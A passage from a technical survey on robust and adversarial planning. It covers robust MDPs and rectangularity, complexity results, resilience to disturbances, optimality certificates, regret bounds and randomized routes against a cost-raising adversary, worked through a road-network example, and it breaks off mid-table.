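Sorting also works for an *L*₁ set, which limits the total change the adversary can make to an action's probabilities. If the lane's normal probabilities are 0.1 for S, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for T, and the changes may add up to at most 0.4, the adversary moves 0.2 from T to S, which gives the same worst case as in the table.

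### Choosing separately at each state

The inner maximum is computed for one action in one state, independently of the rest of the problem. This is valid only if the adversary's choice there doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, an assumption called rectangularity because each coordinate of a point in a rectangle can take any value in its range, whatever the other coordinate is. In a state-action rectangular model, the adversary chooses separately for every action in every state. In a state-rectangular model, it chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on one another.

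Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why the problem becomes tractable when the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state separately. Once the planner has fixed a policy, the adversary faces an MDP of its own, with the same states, the allowed probabilities as actions, and the goal of maximising the cost. Because the choices are separate, the worst ones for each state together form a valid attack on the whole system, which value iteration can find.

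State-action rectangularity also means that an adversary who can change the probabilities at every step does no more harm to a fixed policy than one who sets them once. Iyengar proved this for policies that depend only on the current state. In the gate example, if jamming is the worst choice on the first try, it is still the worst on the second.

With state rectangularity, it matters whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions that share one probability, which can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A high value is bad for one action and a low value is bad for the other. An adversary who sees the action first can hold the agent to an expected reward of 55, but one who must choose first can do no better than setting the probability to 0.5, which gives the agent 75. In such models, the agent may need to pick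 its action at random, since an adversary who could predict the action would know which way to set the probability.

### An adversary with one shared budget

Rectangular models overstate what many adversaries can do. Suppose the driver must pass ten gates and the adversary has one jammer, which it can use at only one gate. If the driver uses the remote everywhere, the expected cost is at most 9 × 1.11 + 1.25 ≈ 11.25. Under a rectangular model, the adversary can jam all ten gates, so the remote's worst-case expected cost is 12.50 and the planner chooses the key, which costs 12 in total. That is 0.75 more than the remote's highest expected cost against one jammer. The remote stays the better choice until the adversary has seven jammers.

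One remedy is to include the adversary's remaining budget in the state. The state "at gate 4, no jammers left" then has different allowed probabilities from "at gate 4, one jammer left", and the enlarged model is rectangular again. With a budget of *k*, there are *k* + 1 copies of each original state. However, the resulting policy may depend on the remaining budget, which the driver may not know. A jammed remote can still work on the first try, so one success doesn't rule out jamming. The driver needs about 100 tries to distinguish a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.9 with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the jamming.

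Counting doesn't work for every shared limit. For example, the adversary may have to fix all the probabilities in advance, under constraints that link many states. Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 how much harder this case is. These are their results for convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members, in discounted problems, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a cost or reward *t* steps ahead by γ*ᵗ*.

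| The adversary chooses separately for | An optimal policy may need | Finding a given policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| each state and action | neither memory nor random choices | polynomial |
| each state | random choices | polynomial |
| neither | memory and random choices | NP-hard |

Grand-Clément gives a proof of the last result that Goh and colleagues developed. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a map of one-way roads has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every place exactly once.

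A token moves between the *n* places on the map, and the planner earns 1 whenever the token is at the starting place. The planner has no decisions to make. The adversary chooses the probability of each move to keep the planner's discounted reward low, so it tries to make the token return as rarely as possible. As usual, the probabilities of the moves out of each place must add up to 1. The proof also requires the probabilities of the moves into each place to add up to 1, which links the choices at different places.

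Under this rule, the token takes at most *n* steps on average to return. Irregular returns with the same average give the planner more reward, because discounting makes the gain from an early return larger than the loss from an equally late one. The adversary therefore does best if the token returns after exactly *n* steps every time, which is possible only if the token can follow a Hamiltonian cycle. The planner's reward can fall to 1/(1 − γ*ⁿ*) if and only if such a cycle exists, so a fast method for finding the worst case would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. Without the extra rule, the adversary could choose the moves from each place separately, and value iteration would find the worst case.

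According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), unless P = NP, no algorithm can even approximate the worst case to within ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε).

An adversary who has to commit in advance also reveals information, so memory can help the planner. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the adversary decides once which is which. With γ = 0.9, a planner without memory earns at most 2.37 in total, by tossing a coin every time. A planner that remembers the first result can pick the right action from then on and earns 4.29. Memory would not help if the adversary could swap the actions before every choice.

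Some models with linked choices are still manageable. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies a model in which a small number *r* of shared factors determine all the probabilities, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. Changing one factor can affect many states, but the adversary's problem is an MDP with only *r* states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers a single limit on the overall distance between the altered and the normal probabilities, similar to a shared budget. It shows that the general hardness proof doesn't apply to this model, and gives algorithms for finding a policy's worst case.

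Links between costs can also make planning computationally hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding even a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the adversary chooses the probabilities separately but picks all the costs together from a finite list.

### Faster algorithms and their limits

Several papers in 2026 settled how quickly a computer can solve state-action rectangular models exactly. Most analyse policy iteration, which finds the worst case for the current policy, switches each state to the best action given the resulting values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The strongest results assume a fixed discount factor and give strongly polynomial algorithms, in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have.

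*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for sets that limit the change in each single probability. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) extends it to *L*₁ sets. It also shows that solving the problem exactly for sets based on straight-line distance is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

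Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, covered general intervals. They also showed how to write the whole robust problem as one linear program when linear constraints describe the sets. Their method writes a fixed number of policy iteration steps as linear constraints. Earlier attempts had produced either approximations or problems without the structure that makes linear programs easy to solve.

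The fixed discount factor matters because, as Suilen and Pérez (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, a polynomial algorithm that took the discount factor as part of the input would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs. Whether parity games have a polynomial algorithm is a long-standing open question. For state-rectangular models, Suilen and Pérez could show only that the problem is in PSPACE. One difficulty is that the best policy can involve irrational numbers even when every number in the input is simple. In an example from Grand-Clément with two states and two actions, the best policy chooses one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%.

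A driver who only wants to reach T has no reason to discount later costs. Meggendorfer and colleagues built a solver for such undiscounted problems that also reports how accurate its answer is. They treat the robust MDP as a game in which the planner and the adversary take turns. Writing out the game can require listing exponentially many adversary moves, so the solver computes the adversary's best move only when needed, for example by sorting. It solved models with a million states in under a minute. Such models are large by the standards of this field, but the driver's problem with ten parcels already has about 39 million states.

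*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) handles larger models by describing the state with separate variables, much as STRIPS does. Its fastest method treats combinations of the variables' probabilities as intervals. This gives the adversary some choices it doesn't have in the actual model, so the method overestimates how bad the worst case is.

General-purpose tools now also support interval models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a tutorial for the verification tool Storm, and *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) describes how to run the sorting step on graphics processors. But *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that neither PRISM nor Storm could compute expected rewards for interval models in which an outcome may become impossible, as when an adversary can block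 it completely. For example, if jamming could lower the remote's success probability to 0, its expected cost would be infinite.

### How many disturbances break a policy

A robust MDP limits how far the adversary can shift each probability but not how often. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) counts the adversary's interventions instead. In its model, a disturbance overrides the agent's action for one step, such as when a gust of wind pushes a drone sideways. Unlike the failures that a K-resilient plan guards against, a disturbance doesn't remove the action, so the agent can try it again.

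The agent must reach a target, or avoid dangerous states, with a probability above a given threshold. A policy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that lowers this probability to the threshold or below. Because the adversary may disturb some journeys more than others, Grover and colleagues measure this number in two ways. The worst-case breaking point is the largest number of disturbances the adversary needs on any journey with a nonzero probability. The expected breaking point is the average number over all journeys.

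Suppose a drone must reach its target with probability above 0.4. Without wind, it always reaches the target. A gust at the first tree makes it crash half the time and otherwise pushes it towards a second tree, where another gust always makes it crash.

| Adversary's strategy | Most gusts on one flight | Average gusts | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust at the first tree only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
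| Gusts at both trees | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gusts at both trees, on 60% of flights | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

One gust per flight isn't enough, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. The expected breaking point is only 0.9, because the adversary can leave 40% of the flights undisturbed. This average is a poor guide to how much a single flight can withstand.

Sometimes no finite number of disturbances is enough to keep the drone from its target. If the drone has to cross a gap and a gust can only push it back one square, the adversary has to repeat the gust forever. In such cases, Grover and colleagues measure the share of steps that the adversary must disturb. If the drone needs one step to return to the gap and is pushed back on the next, the share is one half. This measure matters only when the goal is to reach a target, because when the goal is to avoid dangerous states, a single visit to one is already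 a failure.

To find the expected breaking point of a given policy, the algorithm builds an MDP in which the adversary makes the decisions. In each state, the adversary can either allow the policy's action or disturb it. A linear program then finds the lowest expected number of disturbances needed to make the policy fail often enough. To find the worst-case breaking point, the algorithm solves a series of linear programs. The first allows one disturbance, and each later program allows one more and reuses the previous answer, until the adversary succeeds.

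Finding the most resilient policy is harder because the agent also makes choices. For the worst-case measure, Grover and colleagues turn the problem into a game whose states record how many disturbances the adversary has left. After the agent picks an action, the adversary either accepts it or uses one of the remaining disturbances.

| Measure | Checking a given policy | Finding the most resilient policy |
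|---|---|---|
| Expected number | polynomial time | as hard as stochastic shortest-path games |
| Worst-case number | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Expected share of steps | polynomial time | as hard as stochastic shortest-path games |
| Worst-case share of steps | polynomial time | NP |

The PSPACE and NP entries are upper bounds on computational difficulty. In a stochastic shortest-path game, one player tries to reach a target by a short path while the other tries to lengthen that path. Current algorithms only approximate the solutions to these games, so they don't give the exact expected breaking point of the best policy.

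Under the worst-case measure, the most resilient policy may need to count the disturbances. In one example, a policy that counts them has a breaking point of 2, which no policy that doesn't count them can match. As with jammed gates, a drone can use such a policy only if it can tell a disturbance from ordinary bad luck.

Grover and colleagues count every disturbance equally. If diverting the drone at one place takes ten times as much effort as at another, the adversary's total effort is a better measure than the number of disturbances. They explain that the model can give each disturbance its own weight, but that some of the algorithms would need to change.

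## Proving that a plan is still optimal, or bounding its loss

A defender who already has a plan may only need to know whether it is still good enough. This can mean that the plan is valid (it leads from the initial state to the goal), that it is optimal for the input the planner received, or that it stays optimal or nearly optimal for every input in an uncertainty set. When each cost can vary within an interval, one optimality check on a specially chosen input is enough to check the whole set.

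### Validators and certificates

A plan validator is a program that checks whether a plan works and calculates its cost. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) names three validators: VAL, INVAL and one that has been formally proved correct. For the route S–A–T, a validator checks the route's two steps and reports a cost of 8. It can't determine whether a lower-cost route exists.

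An optimal planner is supposed to rule out any better plan, but optimal planners are complicated programs and can have bugs. Organisers of planning competitions have computed optimal costs in advance with specialised solvers or proved lower bounds on paper, which doesn't help with a new kind of task. Mugdan and colleagues instead made the planner a certifying algorithm, which outputs evidence along with its answer. A separate, much simpler program checks the evidence, so the user doesn't have to trust the planner. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) divides an optimality claim into a solution and a proof that nothing better exists. The plan itself is the solution, so the certificate has to supply the proof.

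On the road network, four lower bounds on the cost of reaching T are enough for the proof: 8 from S, 4 from A, 4 from B and 0 from T itself. The checker doesn't need to know how the planner found them. It tests each road in both directions, checking that the bound at the start is no larger than the road's cost plus the bound at the end. For the road from S to B, for example, 8 ≤ 5 + 4. If all twelve tests succeed, no route from S to T costs less than 8, because the bound has to fall from 8 to 0 along the way and no road lowers it by more than the road costs.

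Most planning tasks have too many states to list a bound for each one. The certificates of Mugdan and colleagues therefore attach bounds to sets of states, which are stored compactly. Their main rule derives new bounds from old ones. Suppose a state that isn't a goal has two applicable actions, which cost 6 and 4 and lead to states with bounds of 2 and 5. Then the state's bound is the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5, which is 8. The planner records the sets and each use of a rule. If it searches without a heuristic, it can calculate the bound for each expanded state from its own records by subtracting the cost of reaching that state from the plan's cost. If it uses A*, it doesn't expand some states because their heuristic estimates are too high, and the heuristic has to supply a proof of each of those estimates.

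Mugdan and colleagues also tried an indirect method that adds a counter for the cost so far and allows only plans that cost less than the one already found. If that plan is optimal, the modified task has no solution, which an existing type of certificate can prove. However, the modified task can be exponentially harder. For example, to turn on *n* lights with *n* switches, A* with a good heuristic expands only *n* states. With the counter, the planner has to expand nearly all of 2ⁿ − 1 states, or about a million for 20 lights.

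The tests used 1,827 competition tasks, with 30 minutes for planning and writing the certificate and four hours for checking it. The counter method ran only on the 1,190 tasks in which every action costs 1, and the table shows the better of its two versions.

| Method | Solved without a certificate | Certificate written | Certificate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost bounds, no heuristic | 700 | 620 | 607 |
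| Cost bounds, *h*max | 793 | 652 | 558 |
| Cost counter | 549 | 339 | 316 |

Writing cost-bound certificates made the planners about ten times slower on average. Some checks ran out of time or memory, but none found a wrong answer. Certificates for *h*max tended to be the largest, because they need a separate proof for every state that the heuristic kept the planner from expanding.

### Certificates made of inequalities

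Dold and colleagues wanted a format that suits more kinds of planner. They write the whole argument in pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of variables that can only be 0 or 1. The certificate describes a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of reaching it. On the road network, the set could contain S at any cost, A and B at a cost of at least 4, and T at a cost of at least 8. The planner supplies proofs of three statements:

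- The set contains the initial state at cost 0.
- No action leads from a pair in the set to a pair outside it, as long as the total stays below the plan's cost.
- The set contains no goal state at less than the plan's cost.

Together these rule out a lower-cost plan, because such a plan would start inside the set, could never leave it, and yet would have to end at a pair outside it.

A* can log most of the certificate as it searches, using placeholders for the plan's cost and filling them in when the search ends. The verifier receives the task, the certificate and the cost calculated by a validator. It checks that the constraints describe the original task, then passes the three proofs to a general-purpose proof checker. Dold and colleagues argue that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor when it uses the heuristic *h*max or pattern databases, which store exact costs for a simplified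 task. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish whether that constant is smaller than the factor of ten that Mugdan and colleagues measured.

Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, gave a machine-checked proof that a valid lower-bound certificate always implies the bound, and that a finished A* search yields a valid certificate. According to the archive entry, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, the AI model Claude Fable 5 formalised the part about A* and its heuristics with little human help.

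A bug in the checking program could still cause it to accept an invalid proof. *PBLean* (2026) describes CakePB, a formally verified checker for pseudo-Boolean proofs that took less than a second on one test problem from graph theory. Checkers from hardware design may also be useful. *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) shows how to translate a planning task with a cost limit into a circuit. It also shows that planning certificates are a special case of the certificates used to prove circuits safe. The main competition for verifying circuits has required such circuit certificates since 2024.

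### A correct proof about a false input

If an adversary falsely reports a delay of 5 on A–T, the certificate for the route through B still passes every test. The driver's trip takes 1 unit longer than necessary because the proof uses the reported travel times.

The same problem can occur on a smaller scale inside the software, because many solvers first translate the user's description into a simpler language, and a certificate usually covers only what happens after that. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, call this a trust gap and close it for one such language by also logging each step of the translation. The counter method of Mugdan and colleagues has this gap, because nobody checks the step that adds the counter. *The Refutation Gap* describes another case, in which the proof covers a logical formula but not the argument for leaving some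 solutions out of it. Logging can extend a proof back to the description that a person typed or a sensor delivered, but it can't establish that the description is true, for example that the road from A to T is really congested.

An old certificate can still be useful when the input changes. If costs rise or roads close, all of the checker's tests on the remaining roads still hold, so 8 remains a lower bound. If A–T then becomes 3 slower, the route through A costs 11, and the driver knows without replanning that its regret is at most 3. (It is actually 2.)

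If a road gets faster or a new one appears, the checker only has to test that road. Suppose S–B falls from 5 to 4. The test 8 ≤ 4 + 4 succeeds, so the old proof still works. If B–T falls from 4 to 3.5 instead, the test 4 ≤ 3.5 + 0 fails, although the route through A is still the cheapest. If a test fails, the defender needs a new proof, which may not exist.

### The worst regret of a given plan

Waiting for each change and then checking it is no help to a driver who must commit to a route now. Suppose the cost of each road *i* lies between a lower limit *lᵢ* and an upper limit *uᵢ*. Let *P* be the driver's route and *Q* any rival. Roads on both routes cancel, so

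cost(*P*) − cost(*Q*) = (cost of roads only on *P*) − (cost of roads only on *Q*).

This difference is largest when the roads only on *P* are at their upper limits and the roads only on *Q* are at their lower limits. The shared roads can have any cost, so they may as well be at their upper limits too. The same input is therefore the worst one for every rival: all roads on *P* at their upper limits and all other roads at their lower limits. A single shortest-path run on that input finds the best rival, and

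maximum regret of *P* = cost of *P* on that input − cost of the cheapest route on that input.

On the road network, the lower limits are the normal costs. The route through A then costs 14 and the route through B costs 9, so the maximum regret is 5, as mentioned earlier. A maximum regret of 0 would mean that the route is optimal for every input in the set. Guarding A–T against delays would reduce it to 0, because the route through A would then cost at most 9, which is never more than the route through B.

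Testing one route this way is easy, although choosing the route with the lowest maximum regret is NP-hard. The test is also far easier than finding the removals that do the most harm to a driver who can replan. If the adversary can slow only some roads at once, the true maximum regret may be lower than the test's result, but not higher. For example, with a single slow road, the regret of the route through A is at most 4.

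For a planning task, an optimal planner replaces the shortest-path run and may take a long time. An ordinary certificate covers only the input it was computed for, but here a proof that no plan costs less than 9 on this one input shows that the regret is at most 5 for every combination of costs in the intervals. If the planner runs out of time, any proven lower bound *L* on the plan cost for that input still limits the regret to 14 − *L*, and any rival plan that a satisficing planner finds gives a lower bound on the maximum regret.

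When plans repeat actions, setting the plan's actions to their upper cost limits can understate its regret. Suppose a delivery plan includes the drive from A to T three times, a rival plan includes it five times, and every drive along that road has the same cost *c*, between 4 and 9. These drives contribute 3*c* − 5*c* = −2*c* to the plan's cost minus the rival's. The worst case for the plan is *c* = 4, which contributes −8, whereas the upper limit of 9 contributes −18.

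In general, if the plan uses an action *m* times, the rival's first *m* uses cost the upper limit and all later ones cost the lower limit. In the example, the plan's three drives cost 27 and the rival's five cost 3 × 9 + 2 × 4 = 35, which gives the correct difference of −8. If the rival used the road only twice, its drives would cost 18 and the difference would be 9, the upper limit for the plan's one extra drive.

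An ordinary planner can apply this rule if the task has two versions of each action, a high-cost one for the first *m* uses and a low-cost one that becomes available afterwards. The planner then has to count how often each action has been used, which can turn every state into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states for a plan with ten vulnerable actions, each used once.

### Bounds that need less information

A defender who doesn't know the limits on changes to each road's cost can still get a guarantee by comparing the chosen plan with the next-best plan. Suppose the next-best plan's total cost is *g* higher. Raising the cost of a road on the chosen plan by 1, or lowering the cost of a road on a rival by 1, narrows the difference between the two plans by at most 1. So if the changes to all roads, counting increases and reductions alike, add up to less than *g*, the chosen plan is still optimal. On the road network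 *g* = 1, and the bound can't be improved, because adding slightly more than 1 to the cost of A–T changes the best route.

The same argument bounds the loss from larger changes. If they add up to *B*, the plan's regret is at most *B* − *g*. An adversary who can add a total of 3 can therefore cause a regret of at most 2, and reaches that maximum by adding all 3 to A–T. If plans can repeat an action, a change to that action's cost counts once for each use.

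The defender can find *g* by removing each of the plan's actions in turn, replanning, and taking the lowest-cost result. This works if the plan uses no action twice. The search can ignore plans that contain all of the original plan's actions and some others, since they can never cost less than the original while costs are non-negative. It can also ignore plans that only reorder the original's actions, because they always cost the same. Top-quality planning finds several of the best plans at once, and *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) deals with certifying its results.

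If every cost may be slightly wrong, the total change over a whole network can be large even though each error is small. A bound on the relative error then works better. Suppose each reported cost *ĉ* is within a fraction *e* of the true cost *c*, so that (1 − *e*)*c* ≤ *ĉ* ≤ (1 + *e*)*c*. Let *P* be the cheapest plan for the reported costs and *P\** the cheapest for the true ones. Then

*c*(*P*) ≤ *ĉ*(*P*)/(1 − *e*) ≤ *ĉ*(*P\**)/(1 − *e*) ≤ *c*(*P\**) · (1 + *e*)/(1 − *e*).

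The middle step holds because *P* is the cheapest plan for the reported costs. With errors of up to 10%, the plan costs at most 1.22 times the true optimum, with 20% at most 1.5 times, and with 50% at most 3 times. The worst case reaches this bound. If two routes truly cost 11 and 9 but both are reported as 9.9, the driver may take the one that costs 11, which is 1.22 times the optimum. The bound also holds when a plan repeats an action, because every use has the same relative error.

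These are the results for a driver who plans with the normal costs and takes the route through A:

| Method | What the defender must know | Extra planning runs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret test | limits for each road | 1 | regret at most 5 |
| Runner-up | total change | 2, one for each road on the route | still optimal if the total change is below 1 |
| Relative error | largest relative error of any road | none | at most 2.25 times the optimum |

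The largest relative error is on A–T, where the reported cost may be 4 and the true cost 9, so *e* = 5/9. Reports in this example never exceed the true cost, so the bound is 1/(1 − *e*) = 2.25. The general formula, which also allows for reports above the true cost, would give 3.5. The real worst case is 14/9, or about 1.56. The bound is higher because it treats every road as being as unreliable as A–T.

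### Removed actions and false shortcuts

Removing an action that an optimal plan doesn't use can never make that plan suboptimal, because the removal creates no new alternatives. To make the defender give up an optimal plan, an adversary has to change the plan itself or make an alternative look better.

| Change to the input | Effect on an optimal plan |
|---|---|
| Removing an action outside the plan, or raising its cost | stays valid and optimal |
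| Removing an action in the plan | no longer valid |
| Raising the cost of an action in the plan | stays valid, may stop being optimal |
| Adding an action, or lowering the cost of one outside the plan | stays valid, may stop being optimal |

A validator immediately detects if an action the plan uses has been removed, and it reports the plan's new total cost if one of its actions now costs more. It can't detect a new alternative because it checks only the plan.

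An adversary can exploit this difference by adding the fictitious road of cost 1 from B to T. A driver who insists on an up-to-date proof of optimality will then switch to the route through B, which has an actual cost of 9, because the old plan no longer appears optimal. A driver who only checks that the old plan is still valid will keep it, at a cost of 8.

A defender therefore doesn't need to recheck the plan when an action outside it is reported to have disappeared, whether the report is true or false. If a new shortcut is reported, the defender can test whether it breaks the old certificate. The fictitious road does, since 4 ≤ 1 + 0 is false, but a new road of cost 1 from A to B would not, since 4 ≤ 1 + 4. Only shortcuts that break the certificate could justify changing the plan, so the defender can reserve independent confirmation for those.

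### Success rates from samples

These guarantees hold for every input within the stated limits. A defender who lacks such limits but has past data can estimate how often a plan succeeds. *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* (Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues) defines a plan's robustness as the probability that it reaches the goal when the initial state comes from a given distribution. This measures the plan's validity rather than its optimality. It is also a weaker guarantee than robustness in the earlier sense, which requires a plan to succeed whatever modelled outside events occur.

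To estimate the probability, they run the plan from *N* sampled initial states and count the successes *S*. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, the rate has a Beta distribution with parameters *S* + 1 and *N* − *S* + 1 after the trials, which gives an interval for the rate. They illustrate this with a slow plan and a fast plan for a car that has to travel a set distance and stop. The slow plan accelerates and brakes less often. The table shows 95% intervals from 1,000 samples, in which the car's drag and acceleration differ from the expected values by up to the stated amount.

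| Largest error | Slow plan succeeds | Fast plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99–100% | 54–60% |
| 5% | 18–22% | 9–12% |
| 10% | 8–12% | 4–7% |

A validator would accept both plans for the expected values, so it would not show that one is much more fragile. Both plans fail most of the time once the errors reach 5%.

Many of these failures are near misses, so Percassi and colleagues also count a plan as successful if it ends within a chosen distance of the goal. They tested traffic-signal plans for a road corridor in Yorkshire, using 90 scenarios from weekday rush hours in early 2022. To succeed 90% of the time, the plans needed a tolerance of about 5% by the most likely estimate, and about 20% by the cautious end of the interval. They had no measurements for a second test, with a two-armed robot, so they assumed a distribution for the errors and acknowledged that it doesn't represent any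 physical system.

### CERT and drifting costs

A driver's information also gets out of date. Attri (2026), in *CERT*, a preprint, describes a planner that continually calculates how far the cost of the best route could have drifted since the last observations. For a road last observed at cost *ĉ*, a time *a* ago, the interval is

*ĉ* ± (λ*q* + ρ*a*).

Here ρ is the fastest rate at which the road's cost can change, and *q* is a margin for measurement errors. Conformal prediction sets *q* to a margin that would have covered a chosen share of the errors in earlier estimates. The factor λ is 1 in normal operation and 2 in a stricter mode that guarantees coverage of the true cost instead of the next noisy measurement.

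CERT then runs two shortest-path searches, one with every interval at its lower end and one with every interval at its upper end. If the intervals are right, the cost of the best route lies between the two results. Suppose the driver observed every road five minutes ago, costs can change by 0.1 per minute, and λ*q* is 0.5. Every interval is then ±1, and the searches return 6 and 10, both for the route through A. That route costs at most 4 more than the best one. The regret test gives a slightly tighter bound with the same intervals. It sets only the route's own roads to their upper ends and all other roads to their lower ends. The route then costs 10 and its best rival costs 7, so the regret is at most 3.

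The claimed confidence falls as the observations behind *q* get older. In eight simulated settings, some of which broke CERT's assumptions, the true optimum was inside its bounds at least 99.2% of the time, although the claimed confidence was only 51% to 66%. When costs jumped suddenly, the typical gap between the bounds was 93, compared with 4 when costs stayed constant, and CERT never reached its target gap of 5.

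Attri also replayed recorded traffic from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The bounds held at least 98.7% of the time, even in runs where a quarter of the recorded changes were faster than the assumed rate. The typical gap between the bounds was 11 to 18 minutes in the Bay Area, but in Los Angeles it was 1.2 to 2.4 hours, which is too wide to tell a driver much.

Part of the reason is that CERT made only one observation every five minutes. If it observes the *L* roads of a route in turn, once per round, its theory limits the gap to

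2*Lq* + ρ*L*(*L* − 1),

where *q* now includes the factor λ and ρ is the drift per round. With ρ = 0.02, drift adds up to 7.6 for a route of 20 roads and 31.2 for one of 40, so doubling the length roughly quadruples this part. Choosing observations well helps. In simulated terrain, looking at the roads that would narrow the gap most gave about half the regret of always looking at the road with the oldest information.

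Ignoring drift is worse. An earlier conformal method, which assumes that new data resemble the old, aimed to cover 90% of travel times in Los Angeles. It met that target when Attri tested it on fresh data, but after three to six hours it covered only 20% to 25%.

### When an adversary chooses the sample

Statistical guarantees describe how often a plan fails on randomly chosen inputs. If a plan succeeds in all 1,000 samples, the method of Percassi and colleagues gives a success rate between 99.7% and 100%, so up to 3 in 1,000 initial states could still make it fail. An adversary who can set the initial state and knows one that makes the plan fail can choose it every time.

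More sampling doesn't solve this when the harmful inputs are rare. If only one of the 20.7 million ways to remove three of 500 actions breaks the plan, 1,000 random samples have about a 1 in 20,700 chance of including it. A search for the worst case, such as the regret test, doesn't depend on chance in this way.

CERT allows for some change between observations, but it assumes that this change stays within a drift limit. An adversary who blocks a road just after the planner observes it immediately violates that assumption. Attri accepts that an adversarial world can violate the model, and notes that the tests with sudden jumps measure the resulting damage but do not limit it.

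Falsified observations are harder to detect than missing ones. If the adversary jams a sensor, the information gets older and the interval widens, so the planner can detect the added uncertainty. If the adversary sends a false reading instead, the age returns to zero and the interval shrinks around the wrong cost. A series of consistent false readings also makes past errors look small, which reduces *q* for all roads that share those error records.

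Even without an adversary, a planner's choice of route can invalidate a statistical bound. Attri tried a tighter upper bound based on the total error along a route, which is valid for a route picked in advance. Applying it to the route the planner had chosen reduced coverage from 100% to 82.3%, because the planner tends to choose routes whose costs it happens to underestimate. CERT avoids this by using the tighter bound only after observing every road on the chosen route again. An adversary can cause the same underestimates on purpose and repeat them when the planner observes the roads again.

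A defender can still use statistics for ordinary errors and add the adversary's physical limits separately. With intervals of ±1 plus the usual caps on the adversary's delays, S–A can take up to 6 and A–T up to 10, while the alternative through B may take as little as 7. The regret test then gives a bound of 16 − 7 = 9. The probability in this guarantee applies only to the ±1 intervals. If they are right, the bound holds for any delays the adversary chooses within the caps.

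## Hiding or altering what the attacker can see

Vie and colleagues suggested that secrecy might be the only way to prevent interference, because a planner must either be predictable or accept some of the extra cost the adversary wanted to cause. They see failure recovery as a way to limit the damage afterwards, although an adversary can attack the recovery planner too.

They recommend hiding the goal, which all five of their adversaries knew. Hiding the planner's heuristic made little difference in their maze experiments.

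Some defences work without secrecy. The direct road from S to T costs 12 whatever the adversary knows, and a K-resilient plan keeps the goal reachable even if the adversary has read it. Secrecy can, however, reduce the cost of protection. If the adversary can slow one road, the best fixed route has a worst-case cost of 11, but a driver who keeps the choice of route secret can reduce the expected cost to about 10.1.

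### Choosing the route at random

Suppose the driver and the adversary choose at the same time, and the driver can't change course later. These are the costs for the two cheapest routes and the two most useful attacks:

| | Adversary slows A–T | Adversary slows B–T |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes through A | 13 | 8 |
| Driver goes through B | 9 | 11 |

If the driver goes through A with probability *p*, the expected cost is 9 + 4*p* when A–T is slow and 11 − 3*p* when B–T is slow. Both equal about 10.14 at *p* = 2/7. With any other *p*, the adversary could raise the expected cost by slowing whichever of these two roads does more harm. Slowing S–A or S–B instead would gain the adversary nothing.

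This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and the random choice is a mixed strategy. The adversary's best strategy is to slow A–T with probability 3/7 and B–T with probability 4/7. Neither side can then do better by changing its own probabilities, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Under attack, the expected cost is 2.14 above the normal cost of 8. Without an attack, the random choice costs 8.71 on average. It is therefore better than always going through B, which costs 9 without an attack and up to 11 with one. Choosing randomly adds an average of 0.71 per trip when there is no attack, so the tension that Vie and colleagues describe is real but mild on this network.

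The average cost matters little to a driver who only has enough fuel for a cost of 12, because a single trip can still cost 13. Being able to change route during the trip can also help more than secrecy. A driver who can see the delay on reaching A, and then switch to B, never has a cost above 10.

Horčík, Torralba and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games*, extended this approach to planning tasks. Their adversary picks one set of extra action costs from a finite list. A task can have far too many plans to write down the whole table, so they use the Double Oracle algorithm, which starts with a few plans and attacks and adds others as needed:

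1. Solve the small game between the current plans and attacks with a linear program.
2. Find the best plan against the adversary's current probabilities. This takes one run of an optimal planner, with every action at its average cost.
3. Find the worst attack on the driver's current probabilities by trying each one on the list.
4. Add the new plan and the new attack to the game, and repeat.

The cost found in step 2 is a lower bound on the value of the full game, and the cost found in step 3 is an upper bound. The algorithm stops when they meet. On the road network it needs three rounds:

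| Round | Routes in the game | Attacks in the game | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
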